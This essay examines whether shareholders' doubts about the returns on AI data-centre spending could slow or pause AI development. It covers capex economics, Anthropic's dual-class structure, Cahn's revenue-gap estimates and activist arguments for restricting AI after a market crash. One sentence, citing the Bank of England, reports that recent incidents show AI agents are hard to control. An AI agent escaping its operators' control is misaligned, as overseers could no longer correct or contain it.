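# Investor Doubts About AI Spending and the Case for Slowing AI Development

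## How shareholders can influence what AI companies spend

Companies developing the most advanced artificial intelligence spend heavily on data centres and chips, and they commit much of the money before they know what the systems will earn. Since 2024, investors have often sold a technology company's shares on hearing that it would spend more. Other people have asked for a slowdown or a pause because they think AI is becoming dangerous faster than anyone is learning to control it, but their warnings have not stopped the building so far. Could investors' doubts about returns stop it, and would a company that wanted to pause find it easier to cite money than safety in public?

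Both questions depend on how much say shareholders have over a company's budget, which is less than one might expect of owners.

### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, which for AI companies are mainly data centres, chips and power equipment. If a company has 100 in cash left from its customers' payments after a year's running costs and spends 60 of it on data centres, the remaining 40 is its free cash flow. It can save that money, pay dividends or buy back its own shares. If it instead raises capex to 110, its free cash flow falls to minus 10, and it must get 10 from savings, lenders or people willing to buy new shares.

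Reported profit falls more slowly than free cash flow because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is used. The extra 50 buys machines that last five years, so it reduces profit by only 10 a year, although the company pays the cash at once. Investors disagree about which measure to watch. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, as saying that investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share than free cash flow). If he is right, shareholders may tolerate negative free cash flow for quite a while and object only as the yearly charges add up.

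Companies also publish capex guidance, a forecast of their capex for the coming quarter or year. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft's managers said they expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter. Guidance is not binding, but it lets investors react to a planned data centre long before it is built.

### How a falling share price can affect the budget

When one investor sells a share to another, the company doesn't gain or lose any cash. Zinner (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic After the IPO* about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. On the second day of trading, the price fell back close to what the first buyers had paid, but Anthropic still had all the money it had raised. A falling share price can therefore affect a company's spending only indirectly.

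The simplest way shareholders can influence spending is by making new capital more expensive. Suppose the invented company has 100 shares worth 10 each and sells new shares to raise the missing 10. At the current price it sells one share, and the existing owners keep 99% of the company. If the price halves, it must sell two, and they keep 98%. That difference gives the company little reason to cancel a data centre. But suppose a young AI developer, also with 100 shares at 10, needs to raise 200 from outside. It must sell 20 new shares at the old price or 40 at the lower one, leaving the existing owners with 83% or 71%. For them, the fall in price is a serious cost. A company that covers its capex from its own operations doesn't face this cost.

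Companies differ in how much outside money they need. Ehsan reports that Microsoft still paid for its capex out of operating cash in the third quarter of 2026, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not and raised money by selling both shares and debt. Developers without a large older business need the most outside money because, as Primack (2026) writes in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, their revenue, though very large, is not keeping pace with their spending.

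Shareholders' influence also depends on when the company needs money. Zinner reports Anthropic's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale alongside it. A later fall in the share price cannot take that money back, but it would start to hurt when the company next needs to raise more. It is hard to tell from outside how soon that will be. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, gives losses of over $80 billion for the year, but an accounting loss can include charges that use no cash, so dividing the $117 billion by that loss would not reliably show how long the money will last.

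Paying staff in shares gives investors influence even over a company that needs no outside money. Technology companies pay their staff partly in stock. When the share price halves, so does that part of an engineer's pay, and the company can hand out more shares, pay more cash or risk losing people to a rival. The share price mattered to Anthropic's staff immediately, because they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The effect on company spending is unclear. Managers who fear losing researchers might cut capital spending to lift the share price, or they might equally keep building because researchers want computers to work with.

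Investors can also publish an open letter asking managers to cut spending, as the investment firm Altimeter did with Meta in 2022. Such a letter has no legal force, but it can influence managers by showing them that other shareholders agree and that some may sell their shares or vote against the board.

Voting gives shareholders in American companies only indirect influence over capital spending. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who draw up the budget, but they don't vote on the budget itself. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's plans to go public, points out that index funds vote on board seats and executive pay, but not on whether to train the next model. These funds matter because they may soon hold a good deal of AI stock for ordinary savers, including through retirement plans, as Revell explains in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026). An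 index fund buys whatever is in its index, so its managers also can't sell a company's shares to protest its spending.

If a company's share price drops far enough, a buyer can acquire it cheaply, replace its managers and cancel their plans. The threat of such a takeover may worry the managers of a small data-centre company, but Microsoft was worth about $3.9 trillion at the end of October 2026, and it is hard to think who could buy it.

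A higher cost of capital influences a company only if it needs outside money. The other channels can also work on a company that funds itself, but they depend on managers who care about their staff, their reputation or their jobs.

### Dual-class shares

Many founders have protected their jobs in advance with dual-class shares, which let a company sell stock to the public while a small group, usually the founders, keeps most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Of all companies that went public that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

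Large investors have fought dual-class shares for years, yet they keep buying them. Returns may explain why. In Ritter's data, dual-class technology companies since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since the founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on it. But investors who refused dual-class shares would still have missed some of the best-performing stocks.

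Anthropic gives shareholders unusually little control. Its seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything and no claim on profits. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints four of the seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and the founders' share decides the other three. Amazon and Google, which have invested billions in the company, hold a class of stock that has almost no votes. Anthropic told buyers in its prospectus that public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders.

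The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plan, who said it would help insulate Anthropic's founders from outside shareholder pressure. Meta's and Alphabet's founders have long held a majority of votes through shares with extra votes, while Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote.

Dual-class shares prevent hostile takeovers and shareholder revolts over directors, and they make public letters from investors much less threatening. They don't protect a company from a rise in the cost of new capital or a fall in the value of staff pay. The founders also still have money at stake. Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding.

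### Which AI developers have public shareholders

As of early December 2026, most leading American AI developers are publicly traded, either directly or through a parent company. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

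OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the large exception. In June it filed confidentially for an initial public offering, at a valuation of $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). By November its president, Greg Brockman, was saying only that OpenAI expected to be ready for an offering in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Going public would not by itself give shareholders control of the board, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business, can currently appoint and remove every director.

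Private backers have a different kind of influence because there are few of them, they negotiate before they invest, and they can refuse to fund the next round. They can also act fast. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he was back within four days after a staff revolt and what Stokel-Walker describes as huge pressure from investors, although that dispute was not about spending.

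Many of the largest backers would also lose business if the spending fell. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the same time, which reduced the further amount that Anthropic could request from it, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic may worry about the company's losses, but it earns money from the purchases that help cause them, so it seems unlikely to push for lower spending.

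Lenders have more reason for caution than shareholders, because they get back only the loan and the agreed interest however well the company does. They therefore care more about the chance of failure than about the size of a success, and they can charge a higher rate, ask for security or decline to lend again. They have the most power over companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, often called neoclouds, which borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computing power. Lenders can also affect an AI developer that has never borrowed from them, because a neocloud that cannot get a loan has less computing power to rent out.

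Public shareholders cannot negotiate with the company in this way. They can only buy, hold or sell. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally obliged to weigh a stated mission against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raises the possibility that some investors would pay less for the stock for that reason. If they did, new capital would cost Anthropic more from the start.

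### Capex cuts, slowdowns and pauses

Shareholders can get a company to spend less without slowing AI development, let alone pausing it. A capex cut is a change in one company's budget. A slowdown is any fall in the rate at which the most capable models improve, whether or not anybody intended it. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to training or developing more capable models.

A company can cut capex without losing computing power by cancelling a data centre and renting the same chips from a neocloud. The expense then appears in its accounts mostly as a running cost or a lease, and another company records the capex. Developers such as Anthropic already rent much of their computing power, so capex figures alone are a poor measure of how much they train. Progress can also slow while capex rises, for instance if a company uses its new chips to serve paying customers and leaves less for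 research. A company could pause training for six months without cancelling any buildings, but if its rivals kept training, the best models might keep improving at nearly the same rate.

A pause might not save much money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists Anthropic's announced commitments to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud and chips and $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and argues that a halt could cause contract problems with partners who are also major investors. Anthropic would probably still owe most of that money if it stopped training new models.

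The essay also uses the stricter idea of a "governed" pause, which stops work on the next model, takes effect before release and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. The events of June 2026 do not qualify. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide because it could not sort its users by nationality. The order led to the withdrawal of finished models but did not stop the training of new ones. A market crash would not qualify either. It might halt a great deal of construction, but nobody would have decided on the halt or could say when it should end.

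Where AI companies have given someone the power to stop a model on safety grounds, they have not given it to shareholders. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit, can halt a model's release. It is less clear who holds this power at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate that such decisions go to the board.

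## Why investors doubt the spending: the "$600 billion question"

Investors who object to AI spending mostly fear that they won't get their money back. The best-known argument for that fear is a short calculation by David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. It estimates how much customers would have to spend on AI products for one year's chip purchases to pay off. Cahn published it in 2023 and has updated it three times since.

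### From chip sales to required revenue

The starting point is Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In September 2023, in *AI's $200B Question*, Cahn expected Nvidia's run rate to reach $50 billion by the end of the year. A run rate is recent sales scaled up to twelve months, so sales of $12.5 billion in one quarter give a run rate of $50 billion.

Cahn doubled this figure to $100 billion because he estimated that for every dollar companies spend on chips, they spend roughly another dollar running them in data centres.

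He then doubled it again to account for the margin that companies want to earn when they pay for computing power and use it to make products such as chatbots or coding tools. At a gross margin of 50%, half of what their customers pay goes on computing, so they must take in $200 billion to cover $100 billion of computing.

Cahn compared this with deliberately generous guesses about AI revenue, which totaled $71 billion a year: $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, $5 billion each for six other companies, and the $1 billion that OpenAI was reportedly earning. He estimated the shortfall, or revenue gap, at more than $125 billion for each year of spending at that level.

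By June 2024 the same method gave $600 billion, and Sequoia's *AI's $600B Question* gave the argument its best-known name. Cahn then put the gap at $500 billion. The table shows all four versions, in billions of dollars. The Nvidia figures for 2024 and 2026 are Cahn's totals divided by four, and the 2025 figure comes from Buteau's *Lessons from David Cahn*.

| Date | Nvidia's run rate | With other data-centre costs | With a 50% margin |
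|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2024 | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| June 2025 | 210 | 420 | 840 |
| July 2026 | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |

The latest version, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026), also uses a second method that leaves Nvidia out. Forecasters expected hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, to spend about $750 billion on data centres in 2026, and doubling that to allow for the margin again gives $1.5 trillion. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hyperscalers are also Nvidia's biggest customers. All four estimates add up to roughly $3 trillion, Cahn's figure for the revenue that everything built since the launch of ChatGPT must eventually earn.

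### How soon the revenue must arrive

Each of Cahn's totals covers the whole working life of one year's purchases, which people often miss. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, for example, reports the $600 billion as revenue that AI must earn every year.

If the equipment lasts five years, $1.5 trillion of lifetime revenue is only $300 billion a year. But the companies will buy more equipment next year. If they keep spending $750 billion a year, they will own two batches in the second year, which together need to earn $600 billion a year, and five batches by the fifth year, which need to earn $1.5 trillion a year. So Dubach's reading is wrong early in a building boom, but it becomes right if spending stays at the same level for as long as the equipment lasts.

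Spreading each of Cahn's four estimates over five years gives a requirement of about $630 billion a year for what companies have bought so far. This figure is rough. It leaves out purchases made between the dates of the estimates, and some of the equipment isn't earning yet because an AI data centre takes about two years to build, as Cahn points out in *AI in 2026*.

Cahn also leaves out what the money could have earned elsewhere. If a company could have earned 10% a year on the $100 it spends on chips, chips that last five years must bring in about $26 a year after running costs, or $132 in all, to match that return. Chips that last three years must bring in about $40 a year.

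A chip can also lose much of its value while it still works. In 2024 Nvidia announced the B100, a chip with 2.5 times the performance of its predecessor for 25% more money, which halved the cost of the same amount of computing. Anyone renting out the older chips would eventually have to cut prices to compete. Sequoia used this example to answer people who compared data centres to railways, which lost their first investors a lot of money but stayed useful for generations. Paul Kedrosky, an investor quoted in Willison (2025), drew the same contrast: "we aren't building century-long infrastructure." Part of the money goes on buildings and power connections, which last much longer than chips, so it is too pessimistic to assume that everything lasts only five years.

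Little of this spending reduces reported profits at first, because accountants spread the cost over several years. By Dubach's figures, $690 billion of capex in 2026 reduces profits by only about $115 billion to $140 billion a year.

### Weak points in the estimate

The 50% margin matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Apoorv Agrawal is a partner at Altimeter, the investment firm that wrote to Meta in 2022. *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课*, 赵's Chinese-language account of his teaching at Stanford, reports his estimate that companies selling AI applications have gross margins of zero to 30%. At 30%, covering $750 billion of data centres takes about $1.1 trillion of revenue instead of $1.5 trillion. At zero, it takes $750 billion. Lower margins would close some of the revenue gap, but only because the sellers would be giving up profit.

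Cahn has also changed his mind about who earns the margin. In 2023 he assigned it only to the buyer of computing power, and noted that the cloud company renting out the chips would need a return on top. In 2026 he assumes the two share it. If each needed its own 50% margin, the revenue required to justify a single year's spending would be $3 trillion, so margins alone can change the answer by a factor of four.

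The allowance for other costs is also unreliable. Memory has become much more expensive, and companies increasingly use chips that Nvidia doesn't make, such as Google's own. Cahn expects both changes to make the Nvidia version of his calculation too low. In 2023 he counted electricity in the first doubling, but it isn't part of capex, so in the version based on the hyperscalers' budgets it has to come out of the margin.

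Another objection is that Cahn looks for revenue in too few places. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, expected nearly all software to include AI, so that AI revenue would be included in the price of ordinary products. Companies could then spread $50 billion of chip purchases over the $5 trillion that the world spends on information technology each year, of which the chips were 1%, as Ben's Bites' *a16z investor* reports. Nvidia's run rate in Cahn's latest estimate would be 7.5% of the same $5 trillion, so the argument is now harder to make. It is still a good reason to distrust any precise figure for "AI revenue".

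### AI revenue in late 2026

Revenue has grown faster than the early sceptics expected. Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and that its run rate passed $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Cahn calls such growth awe-inspiring and says AI coding tools have made it clearer how data centres could pay for themselves.

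The hyperscalers are further behind. Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), they say the six companies need to make $520 billion to $850 billion from AI in 2027, three to four and a half times what they made this year. That implies 2026 AI revenue of about $180 billion.

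Other estimates are much higher. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) discusses a comparison by Callum Williams of The Economist of several independent estimates, including the paper's own. In that comparison, companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. Bernstein and Cummings put this at five to six times what companies earn now on generous assumptions, which implies current revenue of about $500 billion.

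Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Microsoft's Azure cloud business passed $100 billion in annual revenue in the summer, according to the newsletter ARPU, but Azure also runs a lot of software unrelated to AI. Revenue can also be counted twice. When a programmer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power, both companies report revenue, but only the programmer's payment is new money from a customer.

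The generous count falls about $130 billion short of the rough $630 billion a year above, and the stricter count falls about $450 billion short. Both gaps are estimates, but they suggest that AI revenue doesn't yet cover the cost of what companies have already built, and companies are still increasing their spending.

### Economists and central bankers

Bernstein and Cummings reach a conclusion like Cahn's by a more careful method. They calculate how much revenue the six companies need to recoup their spending within the life of the equipment, giving less weight to later revenue. The companies need $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years to break even on what they have spent since 2024, and $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses.

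Forecasters expect the same six companies to spend another $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Including that spending, Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the companies would need to earn $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower figure is about what these companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years. The two economists expect investors to lose patience gradually, which would lower share prices and then AI investment.

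Peck reports that analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs agree that the hyperscalers' AI revenue is still below the break-even point, but are more confident that the returns will come. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*, reports that the consulting firm Bain sets the highest requirement cited here, $6 trillion of yearly revenue by 2031, with spending on its way to $1.5 trillion a year. (Cahn's $1.5 trillion is a revenue figure, and the match is a coincidence.) Bain doesn't think companies can earn that much by making existing work more productive. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, writes that AI will also need to open up new sources of growth.

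Central banks care more about how losses on AI investments would affect everyone else than about shareholders' returns. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customer. If a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on chips, the chip company reports $10 billion of sales before any user has paid for anything. Such sales can make demand look stronger than it is, and they can disappear if the funding stops.

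According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts their total potential exposure at slightly over $4 trillion. This isn't a forecast of losses, because it includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). But it means that a disappointment about AI would also affect pension funds and insurers that didn't choose to invest in it.

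### Two kinds of doubt about returns

Everyone quoted so far could be right about the financial returns and still disagree completely about how useful AI will be. Some investors doubt that AI will be useful enough to pay for its data centres. Others expect it to be extremely useful but think competition will pass most of the gains to users.

In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), Cahn wrote that only artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would justify the investments companies were proposing. He also thought progress was slowing. In December 2025 he predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive later than Silicon Valley had hoped.

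This judgement of progress had changed by 30 November 2026. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) described AI that designs chips and does doctoral-level battery research, and said that the fundamentals of AI had never been stronger. But he wrote that "CapEx and AI are not the same thing." He still thought capex had reached an unsustainable level, and he blamed it for the fall in AI shares.

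A very useful technology can still be a bad investment. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on a data centre that costs $10 million a year to run, and either one could do all the work that customers want, which is worth $60 million a year to them. A single owner could charge nearly $60 million a year. With two owners, each can win the business by undercutting the other, and each has reason to keep cutting as long as the price covers the $10 million, because the $100 million is already spent. As the price falls towards $10 million, customers get nearly all the benefit and the builders may never recover their money.

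Sequoia made this argument in 2024, using airlines as its example, and noted that the owner of the only railway between two cities doesn't face this problem. Bernstein and Cummings extend the argument from data centres to AI models. Large customers such as AT&T are moving some work to open models, which cost far less, and Bernstein and Cummings doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have a strong enough position to earn large profits.

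Prices have not collapsed so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that selling access to models can bring in $100 billion a year for each gigawatt of data-centre power, at gross margins above 90%. Two OpenAI sites totalling 2.7 gigawatts have contracts worth over $150 billion, or about $55 billion per gigawatt, so a fully used site would cover its contract in well under a year at that rate. Few sites can be fully used for paid access, because training new models earns nothing directly and Agrawal estimates that about 95% of ChatGPT's users don't pay. But the SemiAnalysis estimate is evidence against the idea that competition has already eliminated the profit. Agrawal's figures suggest that much of the profit has gone to chip makers, which have received about 75% of AI revenue.

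Only the doubt about usefulness conflicts with the belief that AI is dangerous because it is powerful. An investor who thinks the models are too weak to justify their cost has little reason to worry that people will lose control of them, but one who expects a price war can think the shares are overvalued and still find the technology frightening. The summary of the Bank of England's report questions AI's future earnings and also says that AI capabilities have kept growing and that recent incidents show how hard AI agents are to control.

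Bernstein and Cummings worry mainly about timing. They compare AI to electricity, which supplied 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. Companies buying chips in 2026 can't wait that long for customers. This worry is also compatible with believing AI is dangerous, since a model could become dangerous long before most companies had worked out how to make money with it.

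The price-war argument complicates the hope that investors will slow AI down. Cahn thought from the start that overbuilding would be good in the long run, because a glut of chips makes computing cheaper and lets more people build AI products. In 2024 he expected the harm to fall mainly on investors, while founders benefited from lower costs. His firm, Sequoia, funds the kind of start-up that rents computing power, which gave him a reason to favor this view.

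By November 2026 Cahn was less sure that the builders would escape harm. Software companies survived the downturn of 2022 by cutting staff, but AI start-ups have few staff to cut and spend almost everything on computing. Cheap computing would help only the companies that could still pay for it, and Cahn now expects many start-ups to have to choose between raising money at a much lower valuation and going bankrupt.

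## The case that investor doubt could help slow AI

Some people who want to restrict AI development would welcome the shortage of money that Cahn expects. They hope a crash would leave AI companies too weak to resist new laws. A more modest hope is that shareholders could get companies to build less without a crash.

### Restricting AI companies after a crash

Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner who has worked with the protest group Stop AI and posts under his first name, has made the longest argument for slowing AI through an industry crash. Remmelt (2024), in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, asked readers of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, how their plans would change if the whole industry crashed. He described a brief period in which investment would have dropped, the public would have soured on chatbots, and politicians would have lost interest in AI executives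 who no longer backed their campaigns.

Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that AI companies fend off regulation with money, flattering press coverage and political connections, and that a crash would damage all three at once. He predicted that executives short of funds would struggle against a coordinated campaign, while journalists turned on them and people grew angry about the waste.

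Many safety advocates instead expect governments to act after a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten people but not to cause human extinction. Remmelt thinks waiting for one is risky because nobody knows when it will come, and a model that could cause a convincing accident would already be powerful. Its makers could still raise money by promising a safer version. Governments might not react sensibly either. His example is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which continued after people suspected it had caused a catastrophe.

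He wanted restrictions such as limits on computing power, rules against scraping people's data, protections for workers and liability for faulty products. A commenter, huw, suggested using the lull to pass measures that effective altruists already supported, such as controls on large models and international treaties. Remmelt favoured premarket approval, which would require developers to design each model for stated uses and have independent auditors check its safety tests before release. This would severely restrict frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because companies sell them as able to do almost anything.

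He didn't expect to win these laws by warning about superhuman AI. He thought people would ridicule such warnings after a crash, so the campaign would need groups with other complaints, and the AI safety community had little experience working with them. He proposed funding a movement outside that community. The post's series, *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, also covers how to fund what he calls a resistance movement. When the post appeared on LessWrong, another forum, Seth Herd complained that it didn't say what anyone should do, and Remmelt replied that experienced organisers were still working on the plan.

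Other commenters doubted that a crash would weaken the companies enough. Karthik Tadepalli expected the US government to prop them up because of the competition with China. Remmelt disagreed, but said he would reconsider if he saw support on the scale of the $280 billion CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making. Knight Lee expected that stronger companies would buy the failing ones, people would keep using AI, and only investors would be outraged. Remmelt answered that artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists, some Christians and the families of deepfake victims were already outraged.

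Vladimir Nesov raised the most awkward objection, that the glut of cheap computing Cahn described would also help whoever was still developing AI. Remmelt called this a solid point that he had forgotten. He added that researchers no longer under pressure to ship products might use the cheap chips to invent more efficient kinds of AI, and conceded that a crash alone would not be enough. So his argument depends on the laws passing while the companies are still weak.

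It also depends on a crash. In August 2024 he put the chance at 80% that within five years AI investment and AI shares would both fall heavily and stay down for at least three months. He raised it to 90% that October, cut it to 40% in February 2025 after seeing how much influence technology executives had gained over the US government, and raised it again to 70% in March. The forecast runs until August 2029, so it could still come true, but some of the reasons behind it have weakened. He based it on large losses, cheap competitors and models that were barely improving. The losses have continued, but the models have improved a great deal and revenue has grown quickly.

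### Lower spending without a crash

Shareholders might also slow AI development simply by insisting on cost discipline, meaning that companies spend only what they expect to earn back with an adequate return. Nobody cited here makes this argument in full. Put together from what various people have said, it has four premises:

1. Shareholders already accept a poor return on capital as a reason to spend less.
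2. Accepting that reason doesn't require anyone to believe in an AI catastrophe.
3. One company can act on it without its rivals' agreement.
4. It is easier to stop spending that a company has not yet committed than to stop a finished model.

Support for the claim about returns comes from investors who were not trying to make AI safer. Altimeter gave it as a reason in its letter to Meta, and Bernstein and Cummings expect falling share prices to eventually reduce AI investment.

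Investors could cut AI spending without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe, which would answer an old objection to a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the common objection that advocates would have to convince a huge number of people that AI is dangerous, when they can hardly convince AI professors. Remmelt comes closest to defending the idea that a slowdown doesn't depend on this belief, since he wants restrictions that people would support for other reasons, though he has laws in mind rather than budgets.

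The idea that a company can slow down alone is a reconstruction of the financial case, and it is the largest difference between that case and the safety case. Leaders of AI companies have mostly supported a slowdown only if others join. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) collects several such remarks, including one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who felt they could not safely slow down on their own and wanted governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone.

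A company that pauses for safety while its rivals carry on loses business and leaves most of the danger in place. But cancelling a bad investment saves the company money whatever its rivals do. Suppose a company expects a $10 billion data centre to bring in $8 billion after running costs. Cancelling it saves $2 billion. If rivals keep building and prices fall, the data centre might bring in only $6 billion, and cancelling it would save $4 billion.

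But the example depends on managers judging each data centre by its own earnings. If they think the company with the best model will take most of the market, they may see a $2 billion loss on a data centre as a cheap way to keep competing, and a rival's spending becomes a reason to spend more.

Nesov partly supports the premise about uncommitted spending. He argued that AI companies can reduce training and research at short notice, whereas data centres for serving customers cost much more and take years to pay for themselves. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a slowdown, because training produces more capable models. The comparison with finished models is again a reconstruction. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but doing so would disappoint paying customers. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

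Planned data centres are often delayed or cancelled. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that this had happened to nearly half of the American data centres planned for 2026. Problems with the infrastructure the sites need were the main cause, so this is evidence that plans are easy to stop, but not that investors are stopping them.

### What sceptics and safety advocates have in common

People who think AI is overhyped and people who think it is dangerous can oppose the same new data centre without agreeing on who is right. The first group sees a waste of money, electricity and land, while the second worries that it will be used to train or run models more dangerous than today's.

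Some people think AI is both a poor investment and a danger. Remmelt thought chatbots were a poor business, but also that within 20 years technology companies could automate much physical work and set the world on a path to extinction. For people who fear this, the main benefit of lower spending is more time. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish as saying "Thank God we have more time" when OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people and progress seemed slower than expected.

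Critics on the left have also begun citing investors to support their case. *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that AI companies' finances don't add up, citing moves by investors, bond traders and insurers to protect themselves. This suggests that the financial argument can appeal to people with very different politics.

The agreement may not last. If AI starts to earn back its costs, sceptics who objected to the waste will have less to complain about, just as people who fear powerful AI grow more worried. The two groups already irritate each other. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that some opponents of AI dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labour, said that Sanders's remarks on existential risk had alienated some people on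 the labour left. In February 2026 the safety group Pause AI held a protest in Britain with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears extinction, later complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

### Alliances against data centres

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have made the clearest attempt to bring these groups together. The bill they announced in March 2026 would ban new AI data centres until Congress has passed safeguards to ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in its gains, and that it doesn't raise utility bills or damage communities and the environment. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, to stop the race from moving abroad. Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat" at the announcement, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders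 and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

The bill is cleverly designed: it would give neighbours of a proposed data centre an immediate halt to construction, and it would give safety advocates and unions bargaining power, since construction could not resume until Congress had dealt with their concerns. The American Association of University Professors and a nurses' union have endorsed it. But one experienced forecaster joked to Understanding AI that its chance of passing was "less than zero".

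Local campaigns have achieved much more. Understanding AI cites the research firm Heatmap's finding that developers cancelled over 25 projects, representing more than $50 billion of spending, after local opposition in 2025. Developers cancelled about 40% of the projects that met such opposition. *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (Huq, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 46 of 47 local referendums in November 2026.

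Most of these campaigners want cheaper electricity, clean water and quiet, which they can get if the data centre is built somewhere else. After withdrawing a plan for Matthews, North Carolina, one developer proposed a similar project a hundred miles to the north. In July 2026, New York became the first state to block large new data centres, for up to a year. The governor cited the environment and the power grid, and the state already had hardly any data centres, according to *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (Izaguirre, 2026).

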